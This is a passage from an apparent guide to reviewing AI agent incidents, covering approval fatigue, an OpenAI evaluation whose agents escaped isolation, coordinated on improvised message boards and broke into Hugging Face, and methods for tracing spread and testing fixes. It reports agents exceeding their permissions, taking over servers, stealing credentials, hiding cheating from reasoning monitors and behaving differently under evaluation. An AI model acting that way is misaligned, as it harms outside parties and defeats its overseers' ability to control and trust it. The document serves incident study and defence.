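2. How long did they have, and what else were they doing?
3. How many similar requests or alerts had they already dealt with, and how many of those turned out to matter?
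4. Could they realistically refuse? A stop button is little use if nobody has tested it, or if pressing it means explaining a missed deadline to an angry manager.
5. Could someone undo the action? If so, the person could have said no later and still prevented the harm.

Reviewers should also check exactly what the person approved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old copies of some code. The agent prepared to delete copies on a shared server, though the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine. In the transcript of such a run, the user's request looks like permission but may not cover what the agent did.

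### Approval fatigue

In manual mode, Claude Code needs the user's approval to run most commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, up from the 93% Anthropic reported earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who get many requests stop reading them closely.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a user is catching dangerous commands. Suppose 3 of every 100 commands an agent asks to run are dangerous. A careful user who refuses those three and a careless one who refuses three at random both approve 97%, but the careful user stops every dangerous command and the careless one stops about 3% of them. Dangerous commands are probably rarer than that, in which case a user who refused only those would approve more than 97%.

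A better test is to plant a dangerous request and see who refuses it. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and partway through each session it replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Approving it didn't run anything dangerous. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

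Fatigue may explain the fall from 17% to 5%, but it doesn't explain why five out of six testers approved the command early on. Some may not have understood it. Others may have shown automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system's suggestion despite signs that it is wrong. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than someone responsible for a live database.

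Anthropic ran the study to support making auto mode the default. Its classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands. People caught only 6 of the 116 that it missed, so using both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. But these people approved nearly everything. Anthropic concedes that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks each action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

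Gomes and McPeak, writing for Cursor, another coding tool, make the same complaint about repeated requests in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. Cursor also offers automated review, so both companies have an interest in the conclusion.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Many of them probably want a different design and haven't spotted any danger, but the rate suggests that people engage more with one question about their project than with the hundredth question about a command.

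### How oversight changes with experience

People give Claude Code more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic, users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals about 20% of the time, and users with 750 sessions do so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupt it more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users are moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

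The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* plays down the increase, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double, but they still leave more than 90% of turns alone. Neither figure shows whether people interrupted when it mattered. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17% of interruptions, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

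Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips approval requests. Nearly half of active command-line users have written rules that approve certain commands in advance, and many of those rules are broad enough to allow almost any command. A reviewer who knows only that the product asks for approval could easily assume that a person saw a request that never appeared.

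A company can make its agent's approval requests more useful by limiting them to fewer kinds of action. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its API are irreversible, so an agent that asked only about those would send its user one request for every 125 actions. However, the estimate comes from a model that rated each action separately, and an action such as reading a password may look harmless until the agent uses the password in the next step.

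### Two decisions before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's staff had two clear chances to stop the agents in the two weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June they had to decide whether to stop an evaluation after an alert, and on 7 July whether to resume evaluations after a security incident. This table applies the five questions to both decisions, using the accounts from OpenAI and METR.

| Question | 27 June: stop the evaluation? | 7 July: resume evaluations? |
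|---|---|---|
| What did staff see? | A network scan by agents that were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems | A takeover of that server, and the repairs made since |
| How long did they have? | Not reported, though agents stayed active on the server for another week | About two days after the alert on 5 July |
| How many similar cases had they handled? | Not reported | Not reported |
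| Could they say no? | Probably, since responders stopped other runs within hours on 19 July | Yes, because OpenAI had already paused a number of evaluations |
| Could someone undo the result? | A stopped evaluation can run again later | Not once agents had taken another company's data |

On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Criticism of that advice relies partly on hindsight, because responders didn't discover until 5 July that agents had gained administrator control of the server on 26 June.

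The staff had enough information to justify a pause. OpenAI had designed the environment to keep each run separate, so the message board and the route to other systems showed that the isolation wasn't working, whatever the agents were trying to do. OpenAI says that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, but the staff could have recognized this one at the time.

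Stopping the evaluation on 27 June would probably have kept agents from gaining, two days later, a lasting ability to run their own code on the server. It might not have prevented the intrusion into Hugging Face, which came from new runs on a rebuilt server, through a different flaw. To prevent that intrusion, OpenAI would also have had to find out why its agents were cooperating before it ran the evaluation again.

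The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. By then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over one of its servers. Its responders had known about the message board since June, but the leaders of incident response still didn't know. A blameless review would establish where the information stopped, for example whether the June alert and the July outage had separate records that nobody compared. OpenAI's report doesn't explain this.

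At the time, nobody at OpenAI knew about the second flaw in the server. The company also learned only later, by reviewing its research model's past reasoning, that the model had picked up the habit of using improvised message boards during training.

The repairs may have seemed to be working. According to OpenAI, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed on 6 July. These failures were some evidence that the known route was closed, but they gave little indication of what many determined agents would try next. The first agents in METR's dataset started at about 21:00 on 7 July, and agents reached the internet about three hours later.

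OpenAI resumed with tens of thousands of agents, but it could have started with a small group. If one agent in fifty was inclined to look for a way out, a first batch of 100 would have had an 87% chance of including at least one. To catch it, someone would also have had to read the transcripts. METR reports that the company approved the restart, but neither report identifies who approved it or what conditions they set.

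### The 30-minute rule and decision rights

On 27 June the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. Under OpenAI's new rule, staff should pause an evaluation after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, so they now need a good reason to continue.

However, the rule might not have changed the decision in June, because the alert wasn't false. Agents really were scanning the network, and staff apparently judged this acceptable. If "false positive" can also mean "normal for this kind of test", a responder could make the same decision again. The rule also covers only the most severe alerts, and a network scan might not count as one. OpenAI is drafting a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. The list would help with both problems.

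OpenAI is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert within a short period. This is safer than treating silence as consent, as some of the agents did with each other. METR describes one agent that announced a risky step on the message board, gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it, and went ahead when none replied.

OpenAI also plans to define who may pause or end an activity, isolate systems, coordinate warnings to affected parties and approve a restart. This seems overdue, because OpenAI says that its on-call staff "advised" against a stop in June but not who would have decided if they had advised stopping. The company is also building tools that can halt all its evaluations of a given task or type of agent, because authority to stop an evaluation doesn't help much if nobody can find all of its runs.

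### The cost of needless stops

Pausing has costs too. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is real, *H* the harm that a pause would prevent and *C* the cost of a needless pause. On average, pausing is worth it when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose a needless pause costs $50,000 in delay and idle computers, and a real incident would cost $5 million. Staff should then pause the agent whenever an alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. Even a responder who is 95% sure the alert is false should pause, because continuing has an expected cost of $250,000, compared with $47,500 for pausing.

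If each needless pause costs $50,000, a company with 100 false alerts a month would spend $5 million a month on these pauses, and its staff would soon be under pressure to classify alerts as less severe. The better response is to reduce false alerts and make pauses cheaper, for instance by saving each run so it can resume where it stopped.

Stopping some agents abruptly is risky. If someone halts the shop's agent after it sends a payment but before it records the refund, the next run may pay the customer again. The shop would need a stop control that finishes or reverses the current payment before halting the agent.

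### "A human in the loop would have prevented it"

After an incident, people often argue that a person should have been overseeing the agent. The argument goes like this:

1. A person would have seen the harmful action in time to prevent it.
2. They would have understood that it was harmful.
3. They would have had the authority and means to stop it, and would have used them.
4. Therefore, a human in the loop would have prevented the incident.

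Jason Lemkin was working with the Replit agent when it deleted his live database. If the agent had been forced to tell him what it was about to delete and wait for his approval, he would very probably have stopped it, unless the request looked just like dozens of routine ones he had already approved.

An approver at the shop would have had plenty of time and could easily have refused, but without an order number wouldn't have spotted the wrong Moreno. In Yue's case, the third premise fails because her stop messages didn't work.

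In the Hugging Face incident, all three premises are doubtful if a person has to approve individual actions. Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through their main board in about five days, roughly ten a minute, and that was only part of their activity. Many of these were also hard for a person to follow. METR quotes the first request for help on that board as "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". The agent posted it by creating a directory with that name, so an approver would have seen a request to create an oddly named directory on a server the agent was allowed to use.

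An approver who had to review only attempts to contact another company would have had an easier job. But that check depends on an enforced boundary that sends every such attempt to a person, and the agents got out through routes OpenAI hadn't secured.

Anyone who argues that a human would have prevented the intrusion also has to explain why the staff who handled the June alert didn't. A more defensible claim is that someone with clear authority who understood the messages could have prevented it by refusing to resume on 7 July.

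Agents can also bring in a person themselves. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The company warns that Claude Code may not be asking at the right moments. An agent may also recognise a problem and still go ahead, as happened during the Hugging Face incident. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% quickly joined in, even though agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

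A late stop could still have limited the damage. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once. The 11 agents that METR identified as the most important coordinators were all gone by early that day. METR thinks an outside process probably ended the runs, but doesn't know which one. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply, although METR thinks a lack of useful results also contributed. The remaining agents downloaded a large private file later that day, so a person trying to end the attack would have needed to stop every agent.

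## How a failure reaches other agents and organisations

Stopping an agent ends only its own run. Other agents may already have acted on something it wrote, or they may have the same fault and fail independently. Reviewers need to know which happened, because the repairs are different.

### Cascade, contagion and common cause

In a cascade, one agent's bad output becomes another agent's input. The online shop's refund agent records a refund for a kettle that never broke, and the stock-keeping agent, which has made no mistake of its own, orders a replacement.

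In contagion, an agent adopts a behaviour or an instruction from another agent and passes it on. Suppose the shop also has a complaints agent. It reads the refund agent's note that the first search result is the right customer, starts to follow the note, and copies it into the instructions it writes for a third agent.

In a common-cause failure, agents fail in the same way because they share something, such as a model, prompt, credential or tool. If the refund and complaints agents both use the search tool that leaves out order numbers, both may pick the wrong Moreno even if neither reads anything the other wrote.

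| Pattern | What to expect in the logs | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade | Each later agent read the bad output before it failed, and agents that didn't read it are fine | Correcting the output and everything built on it |
| Contagion | Each new agent saw the behaviour before copying it, and others then picked it up from that agent | Removing every copy of the message, or limiting who can read it |
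| Common cause | Some agents failed before any contact with each other, often soon after a change they share | Repairing the part they share |

Suppose that at 09:00 someone rewords a prompt that both the refund agent and the complaints agent use. The refund agent picks the wrong customer at 09:10. The complaints agent does the same at 09:12 but doesn't read the refund agent's note until 11:00. The note can't have caused the 09:12 error, so the reviewers should look at the prompt and the search tool. If the complaints agent had read the note at 09:11, the reviewers would still need to resample its choice without the note, since it might have made the same mistake anyway.

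A behaviour can appear in several agents because they share a common cause or because one copies another. On the message board that OpenAI's agents used in July, messages piled up until the list was hard to read. On 9 July an agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages to itself, but nobody used it. About five hours later a second agent ran into the same crowding and created its own mailbox. METR believes it did so independently, which points to a common cause. Some eight hours after that, a new mailbox appeared, and about seven minutes later another agent inspected it and decided in its reasoning to copy the idea, which is contagion. Deleting the first mailbox would not have prevented the later ones.

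Reviewers also need to know how accurate reconstructed times are. METR tested its method on about 139,000 actions whose real times it knew. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. Two events in different transcripts with estimated times a minute apart could therefore have happened in either order. The order of events within one transcript is more dependable. If an agent reads a message at one step and copies it at a later one, reviewers can tell which happened first from the order of the steps.

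### A simple model of spread

Suppose each message reaches *k* agents that haven't seen it before, and each of them adopts the behaviour with probability *q*. Those that adopt it then send a message of their own. One agent leads on average to *kq* new ones, those lead to (*kq*)² more, and so on. The spread grows if *kq* is greater than 1 and dies out if it is less.

With *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.3, *kq* is 1.5. The tenth round adds about 58 new adopters on average, bringing the total to about 171, including the first agent. If the company cuts the audience for each message to three, *kq* falls to 0.9, and the average total never exceeds 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 agents, however long the process runs. Keeping *k* at 5 and lowering *q* to 0.18 would have the same effect.

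These are averages, and luck matters a lot at the start. At *k* = 5 and *q* = 0.3, there is a 17% chance that none of the first five agents adopts the behaviour, and a 32% chance that the spread dies out at some point. A behaviour that reached two agents and stopped may therefore be a near miss, and is only weak evidence that the system is safe.

The model leaves out several things that matter for real agents:

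- A message in a shared store stays there, so its audience keeps growing. If 500 agents eventually read it, the spread can grow even when only 1 reader in 400 adopts the behaviour.
- The number of agents is limited, and many readers will have adopted the behaviour already. This slows the spread.
- An agent may be more willing to do something when it can see many others doing it, so *q* can rise as the behaviour spreads.
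- Some agents have far more influence than others.
- The company may launch more agents while the spread is under way.

Reviewers can still estimate *k* and *q* if they have the transcripts. They count how many agents read a given message and how many of those then began the behaviour. They can resample without the message to estimate how many would have begun it anyway.

### The message board

The board began with tasks that agents couldn't finish. According to OpenAI, on 8 May 2026 an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. While looking for a way around this, it happened to leave a file on the package server. On 12 May an agent that lacked a protein database guessed that another agent might have it, and left a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began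 to find such notes.

OpenAI's move to a fresh server on 6 July erased the messages, but by 17:00 UTC on 8 July some agents were again leaving messages for each other on a board. About five hours later, an agent with an impossible task, unaware of that board, set up what became the main one. Two independent boards in one day suggest a common cause. The agents shared a server and mostly ran on one research model, many of their tasks were impossible, and the model had learned in training to improvise such channels. OpenAI thinks the model picked this up from training with an official tool for collaboration between agents, where working together helps.

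After that, the board grew at least partly by contagion, as agents found it, read what others had written and began posting. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. Three hours later, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more agents arrived on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches. A reviewer who fitted the spread model to the final total without allowing for those launches would overestimate how contagious the board was.

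About 1,200 agents took part, each supposed to be alone in its own sandbox, or isolated test environment. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Between 7 and 13 July, METR counted about 37,000 messages that shared information or ideas, 19,000 questions and requests, and 7,000 reports of results. Fewer than 4,000 were coordination messages such as plans, claims on a piece of work and requests to hold off.

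About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one of them showed that it could read files from a Hugging Face server, and another repeated this and posted the result. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%.

Most of the agents don't seem to have joined because another agent told them to. In METR's rough classification of 100 agents' motives, only 25 had an assignment or were dividing up work. Interest in the scorer and in solutions was widespread. In addition, 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, 44 were exploring opportunistically, and 21 wanted to help their peers. Assignments mattered more on the board as a whole. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work, directly or through others, from a single coordinating agent.

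The attack probably spread so easily because the agents already had the same aim. Many had impossible tasks, and they shared the mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts, so news of a way into Hugging Face was useful to nearly every agent that read it. In the model, a common cause had raised *q* before the message arrived.

Agents also harmed each other. On 9 July one agent urged another to try an experiment that might permanently crash its run. The second agent agreed and announced the test. Its transcript ends right afterwards, and it never reported back. Others then warned the board not to repeat the experiment.

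No agent told a person about any of this. METR searched all of its transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One agent that saw a private key in some logs called for urgent containment, but only on the message board. A company therefore shouldn't count on its agents to report one another.

### What experiments show about spreading errors

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains why cascading failures might be common. A language model can be excellent at one task and poor at a closely related one, so an agent that seemed competent may make an error without warning. The paper argues that an agent given a dubious result typically accepts it and builds on it, whereas a human colleague might question it.

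Experiments can test how often failures spread between agents. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) passes answers along chains of two, three, five and seven agents. It scores 500 responses from the two-agent chains and 750 from the three-agent ones, or 250 runs of each if every agent answers once. The scoring tracks whether a false claim grows, shrinks or disappears along the chain. It also covers overcorrection, which is useful because adding an agent to check the others can introduce errors as well as remove them.

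In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used this to predict how errors would spread through a system. They tested three models from the Qwen family, six ways of arranging the agents, and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks. Their predicted ranking of conditions by how readily errors spread had an average correlation of 0.84 with the observed ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A statistical model that predicted the outcome directly reached 0.47.

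This could help reviewers, because testing one agent's response to a bad message takes far fewer resources than re-running the whole system. The stock-keeping agent's reviewers could give it a hundred false refund records and count the resulting orders. However, Yu and colleagues studied systems that answer questions, and the method may work less well for agents that use tools for days and choose whose messages to read.

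The message board suggests that agents correct each other when they can check a claim. One early theory was that the agents' environments sometimes crashed and restarted because they were short of memory. It lost support after other agents reported restarts with little memory in use. Forecasts did some damage before anyone could check them. One agent predicted a wave of restarts from the gap between two earlier waves and persuaded others to hurry their experiments. No wave came at the predicted time. The false belief about the scorer was harder to correct because scoring took place only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped.

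OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, included cascading failures in its top ten risks for agents in December 2025. Tenable (2025) describes a cascading failure as a single error or false signal that spreads through linked agents and amplifies the damage. *Cascading Failures in Agentic AI*, a draft of the OWASP entry by Henderson and Nagpal, lists hallucinations, malicious inputs, corrupted tools and compromised memory among the possible starting points.

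The category fits cascades and much of contagion, but it fits common causes badly because agents can fail from the same cause without anything passing between them. A company that used it as a checklist could trace every message, find no link and wrongly conclude that two failures were unrelated.

Another OWASP category covers insecure communication between agents. Palo Alto Networks warns that without encryption, authentication or checks on meaning, someone can tamper with messages or manipulate an agent's goals. OpenAI's agents partly solved this problem themselves. On 13 July, after one had accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 agents published keys for signing their messages, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature can prove which agent sent a request, but it doesn't authorise the request, and these agents had no authority to give each other orders.

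### Whether each agent can have its own review

Reviewing each agent separately would be simpler. Each agent has its own transcript, which should include, as inputs, any messages it read from other agents. Reviewers could read the transcripts one at a time and combine the findings at the end.

This can work for a short cascade. The stock-keeping agent's transcript contains the false refund record, so its reviewer will see that bad input led to the order and can ask who wrote the record.

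Reviewing each failure separately can miss a common cause. Suppose each of 20 agents has a 1% chance of making a certain error on any day, and five make it on the same day. Someone who reviews only one of the five cases may find that the model seldom repeats the error when rerun from the same point, and put it down to chance. Five separate reviewers could all reach that conclusion in good faith. But if the errors were independent, the probability of five or more on one day would be about 1 in 700,000. Only a reviewer who compares the cases would see that the agents probably share a fault.

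A failure that spreads between agents is hard to review from messages alone, because a message's meaning often depends on who wrote it and why. METR found messages on the agents' message board hard to understand in isolation and relied heavily on tracing them to the agents that had written and read them. At first it had only about 285 transcripts. When OpenAI later checked around 300 messages that were clearly about the attack, it could trace only 25% of them to agents in those transcripts. From these transcripts, METR was very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. It could reconstruct the large joint projects only after OpenAI supplied a nearly complete set.

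The first set of transcripts wasn't small, and OpenAI had picked them because they contained signs of the intrusion. They were therefore probably among the most informative to read individually, but they were missing most of the other side of the conversation.

Reviewers still need separate reviews to establish what each important agent read and did, and because resampling works on one agent's decision at a time. But they should choose their next transcript by following messages, and before closing any individual review they should compare the failure with others from the same period. If two agents have no shared store and no way to exchange messages, reviewers can rule out cascade and contagion, but they still have to check for a common cause.

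### Drawing the boundary of the impact

Reviewers can find out how far a failure reached by listing everything the failing agent could write to, use or hand over, and checking each item. This table gives the main kinds of item, with examples from OpenAI and METR.

| What to list | What to check | In the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Shared stores | Who has read or run what the agent left there | Agents replaced a trusted software image on the package server with their own; OpenAI found no evidence that any workload ran it |
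| Credentials | What each one opens, and whether it can create others | OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created |
| Memory and notes | Which later runs load them | Agents that found the board after 13 July picked up message signing from earlier ones |
| Downstream agents and models | Which agents used the output, and which models came from the one that failed | On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and models derived from it |
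| Outside parties | Whose accounts, data or software the agent touched | Hugging Face, some of its users, and account holders at other services |

Each check can add items to the list. If the complaints agent has read the bad note, everything it wrote afterwards goes on the list too. The reviewers can stop when a full round of checks adds nothing new. They should record "we checked and found nothing" separately from "we had no logs to check", because an item without logs may still be affected.

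Test results also belong on the list if people rely on them. Some agents on the board helped each other with the intended solutions to their tasks. Any score an agent earned this way would make the model look more capable than it is alone.

It took some time to identify the outside parties in the Hugging Face incident. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that by 28 July OpenAI had counted four accounts on four public services that its models had broken into. OpenAI's August report describes two of the outside footholds in more detail. Agents took over an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open to anyone, and worked from there. They also used a leaked credential to get into an account at an unnamed company, where they stored stolen credentials and other material from 9 to 13 July.

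By the end of 13 July, most of the agents active on the board had stopped and Hugging Face had locked out the rest. But the agents had left access material on the package server. On 19 July, in a separate evaluation, agents running on a different internal model found this material and used it to regain administrator control. It let them create new administrator credentials whenever they needed them, so deleting the old accounts wouldn't have kept them out.

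Responders therefore had to stop the agents and also clean up the places they had used. On 20 July OpenAI disabled 311 areas of the package server that agents had used for messages. It also preserved the public files in the outside account before arranging their removal. This order mattered because the files turned out to contain the Hugging Face credentials that linked the two companies' investigations.

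At the shop, the same exercise would take an afternoon. Someone would delete the note from every agent's memory, cancel the replacement kettles, correct the refund records and write to the customers who were paid by mistake or didn't receive a payment they were due.

### Who is responsible, and when to tell them

Several organisations and people contributed to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI ran the agents and designed their isolation. JFrog's package server software had flaws, Hugging Face had vulnerabilities, a Modal customer had left an application unprotected, and some Hugging Face users had exposed their credentials in public. Each party can fix the problems it contributed. But only OpenAI chose to run the agents, and exposing credentials doesn't give anyone permission to use them.

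The organisation that runs an agent should be responsible for stopping it, keeping its records and warning anyone it affects, because usually nobody else can. For example, Hugging Face could lock the agents out, but only OpenAI could end their runs.

Responsibility is harder to divide when each side has an agent. Suppose the shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to redirect a parcel to the wrong address, and the courier's agent agrees. The shop is responsible for the wrong request. If the courier had promised to confirm changes with the recipient and didn't, it is responsible for that failure. If neither company had promised anything, each can reasonably argue that the other should have checked. A contract could settle in advance who verifies what, who can halt the exchange and how long each side keeps its transcripts. A post-incident review can help answer the legal question of who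 pays, but it can't decide it.

The companies will probably need each other's records as well. The stolen credentials linked OpenAI's investigation to Hugging Face's, and so did two things Hugging Face had seen: the address of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. Future cases may be more complicated. METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. If such a board were on a public website, agents from several companies could meet there, and no single company would have all the transcripts.

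An outside party should hear as soon as there is credible evidence that it may need to act, even if nobody yet knows the cause. OpenAI did this with JFrog on 6 July, the day after finding that agents had taken over its server, and with Hugging Face on 20 July. With the Medicare portal, however, it spent 29 days checking first. The first notice can be short, but it needs to list the times, accounts and credentials involved, so that the recipient can search its own logs, and to state plainly what the sender doesn't know.

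Early notices will sometimes be wrong, and a private message is easier to correct, which is a good reason to send them privately. In July, reports that OpenAI's agents had got into Modal's systems became public before the details were clear. According to Forlini, Hugging Face then updated its account to say that Modal's infrastructure "was not compromised in any way" and that the weak point was a customer's unsecured application.

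The company should next tell the people whose data the agent exposed, once it knows roughly what the agent took. It can delay a public account until the affected parties have fixed any flaw the account would reveal. A company that is free to choose may never publish one, and Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish as much detail as it did. Companies whose agents deal with each other can avoid relying on goodwill for the first private notice by agreeing on a deadline for it, such as 24 hours after the first credible evidence of a failure.

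## Corrective actions and outside checks on the review

Once reviewers know what contributed to a failure, they have to choose fixes and find out whether the fixes work. If the failure harmed people outside the company, someone independent may also need to check the review.

### Ranking the fixes

The model may well behave badly again, so a fix is more dependable if it works even then. This table lists five kinds of fix for the online shop, starting with the one that relies least on the model.

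| Fix | At the shop | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a capability | Take away the tool that saves notes to memory | No other route to the same harm |
| Enforce a limit | Make the payment service reject anyone except the customer who opened the ticket | Correct code for matching tickets to customers |
| Add a monitor | Have a second model check each recipient | The monitor noticing the error, and something then stopping the payment |
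| Change the prompt | Tell the agent to ask for an order number | The model following the instruction |
| Retrain the model | Have the developer train it to check identities | The model applying its training to new cases |

Monitors are in the middle because an agent can sometimes fool them. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system in 2026 and found several new weaknesses.

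Prompts help keep agents within their rules, but not enough to rely on alone. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes Siren, a test in which Anthropic gave six Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with useful material just outside the permitted area. Stating the rules explicitly reduced the models' attempts to go beyond them. Anthropic still warns customers in its documentation that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises them to restrict network access as well.

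A fix near the bottom of the table can still be worth making. Retraining affects the model everywhere it works, including places where nobody thought to build a limit. Anthropic believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented its own incidents, but it also believes Claude should behave well when other defences fail. A company that rents its model usually can't retrain it, so it has to rely more on the other fixes.

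ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic responded by blocking outbound traffic by default on its computing clusters, reducing the number of accounts that can reach model weights or customer data, and changing the models themselves. It also asked outside testers to confirm whether each task is possible. This last fix doesn't fit the table because it gives the model less reason to misbehave. It is an easy precaution if impossible tasks helped lead OpenAI's agents to exceed their limits.

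### Why fixing one transcript isn't enough

The quickest fix often prevents only an exact repeat. The shop could add a rule that sends Ana Moreno's refunds to the right account. Her ticket would then pass every re-run, but the next two customers who share a name would have the same problem.

A single transcript can also make a model look safer than it is. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When Anthropic resampled the run, the model continued the attack most of the time. A reviewer who relied on the original transcript alone might have concluded that the model's own caution was an adequate safeguard.

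Retraining can hide a problem if developers train against its visible signs. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) describes a model that sometimes cheated on coding tasks by fooling the tests. During training, a second model read its written reasoning, and the first model received a penalty when that reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure from these penalties, the model kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Training still rewarded it for passing the tests, so it scored highest when it cheated without mentioning it.

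In a hypothetical example, a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs, and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 90 of them. After training against the monitor, the model cheats in 80 runs and the monitor catches 8. Detections have fallen by 91%, although cheating has fallen by only 20%. Reviewers should therefore judge a fix by what the agent did, using evidence that was not used in its training. Developers can also change the reward so that it no longer favors cheating, and avoid training against the written reasoning so that monitors can still use it.

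A fix can help before anyone knows the cause. Anthropic looked for the origin of what it calls biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. It found examples in its training runs, but they didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding them. Anthropic found no single root cause, but adding more alignment training reduced the behaviour on a test it had kept out of training. This is decent evidence that the fix works beyond the cases the model trained on, although it is hard to say how far without knowing the cause.

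### How many runs a test needs

If reviewers apply a fix and then see no failures in 300 independent runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% at the 95% confidence level. This bound comes from the same formula used for re-running a rare failure.

The strength of this evidence depends on the failure rate before the fix. With the bad note in its memory, the shop's agent chose the wrong customer 62% of the time, so 300 clean runs would be overwhelming evidence of an improvement. If the original rate had been 0.5%, 300 clean runs would have had a 22% chance of occurring without a fix. A 1% failure rate may still be too high, since it would mean 100 wrong payments a month at 10,000 refunds a month.

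To show that a fix reduced a rare failure, reviewers need to run the agent both with and without it. The number of runs needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ is the failure rate without the fix and *p*₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided 5% test, which would wrongly report a change in either direction 5% of the time if the fix did nothing. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the stated size. A fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300 runs in each arm. For a fall from 62% to 3%, around ten would do.

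If the team tries several fixes, one may appear to work by luck. With ten useless changes to a prompt, there is a 22% chance that at least one will appear to help, even if each gets a properly sized test. The team should retest the best-performing fix on fresh runs. It should also measure how often the agent still does its job, because a fix could prevent payments to the wrong customer by making the agent refuse every refund.

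### Varying the scenario

These calculations assume that the runs represent the situations the agent will face. Suppose a fix always fails in one in ten situations. If reviewers choose one situation at random and run it 300 times, they have a 90% chance of missing the problem. If they instead spread the 300 runs evenly across 30 randomly chosen situations, that chance falls to about 4% (0.9³⁰).

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of runs by

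1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of runs per scenario and ρ measures how alike the results within a scenario are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, then 300 runs spread over 30 scenarios are worth about 55 independent runs. Three hundred runs of one scenario are worth about two.

The shop's reviewers could vary the customers' names, the wording of the complaint, the order of the search results and the errors its tools return. They should also include other ways the same harm could happen, and withhold some scenarios from the people who design the fix, who might otherwise tailor it to the test.

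Even varied tests can mislead if the model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic recreated the situation in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real systems. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't show what they would do on the real internet.

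In a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models did better because of better training or because they were more aware of being evaluated. If they were more aware, much of the improvement could disappear in ordinary use. Researchers could test this by removing signs that the model is being evaluated and checking whether the failure rate rises.

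### When to reopen the review

When a company closes a review, it should decide what would make it reopen the review. The clearest reason is a new model. In the Siren test, according to Exame, Mythos 5 misused forbidden material in 25.8% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 12.7%, and the Claude 5.5 series and Mythos 5.2 in between 0.6% and 1.6%. These rates don't estimate how often models misbehave in everyday work, but they differ so much that a test of one version is weak evidence about another. Newer models did better in this test, but a company can't assume every update will be an improvement.

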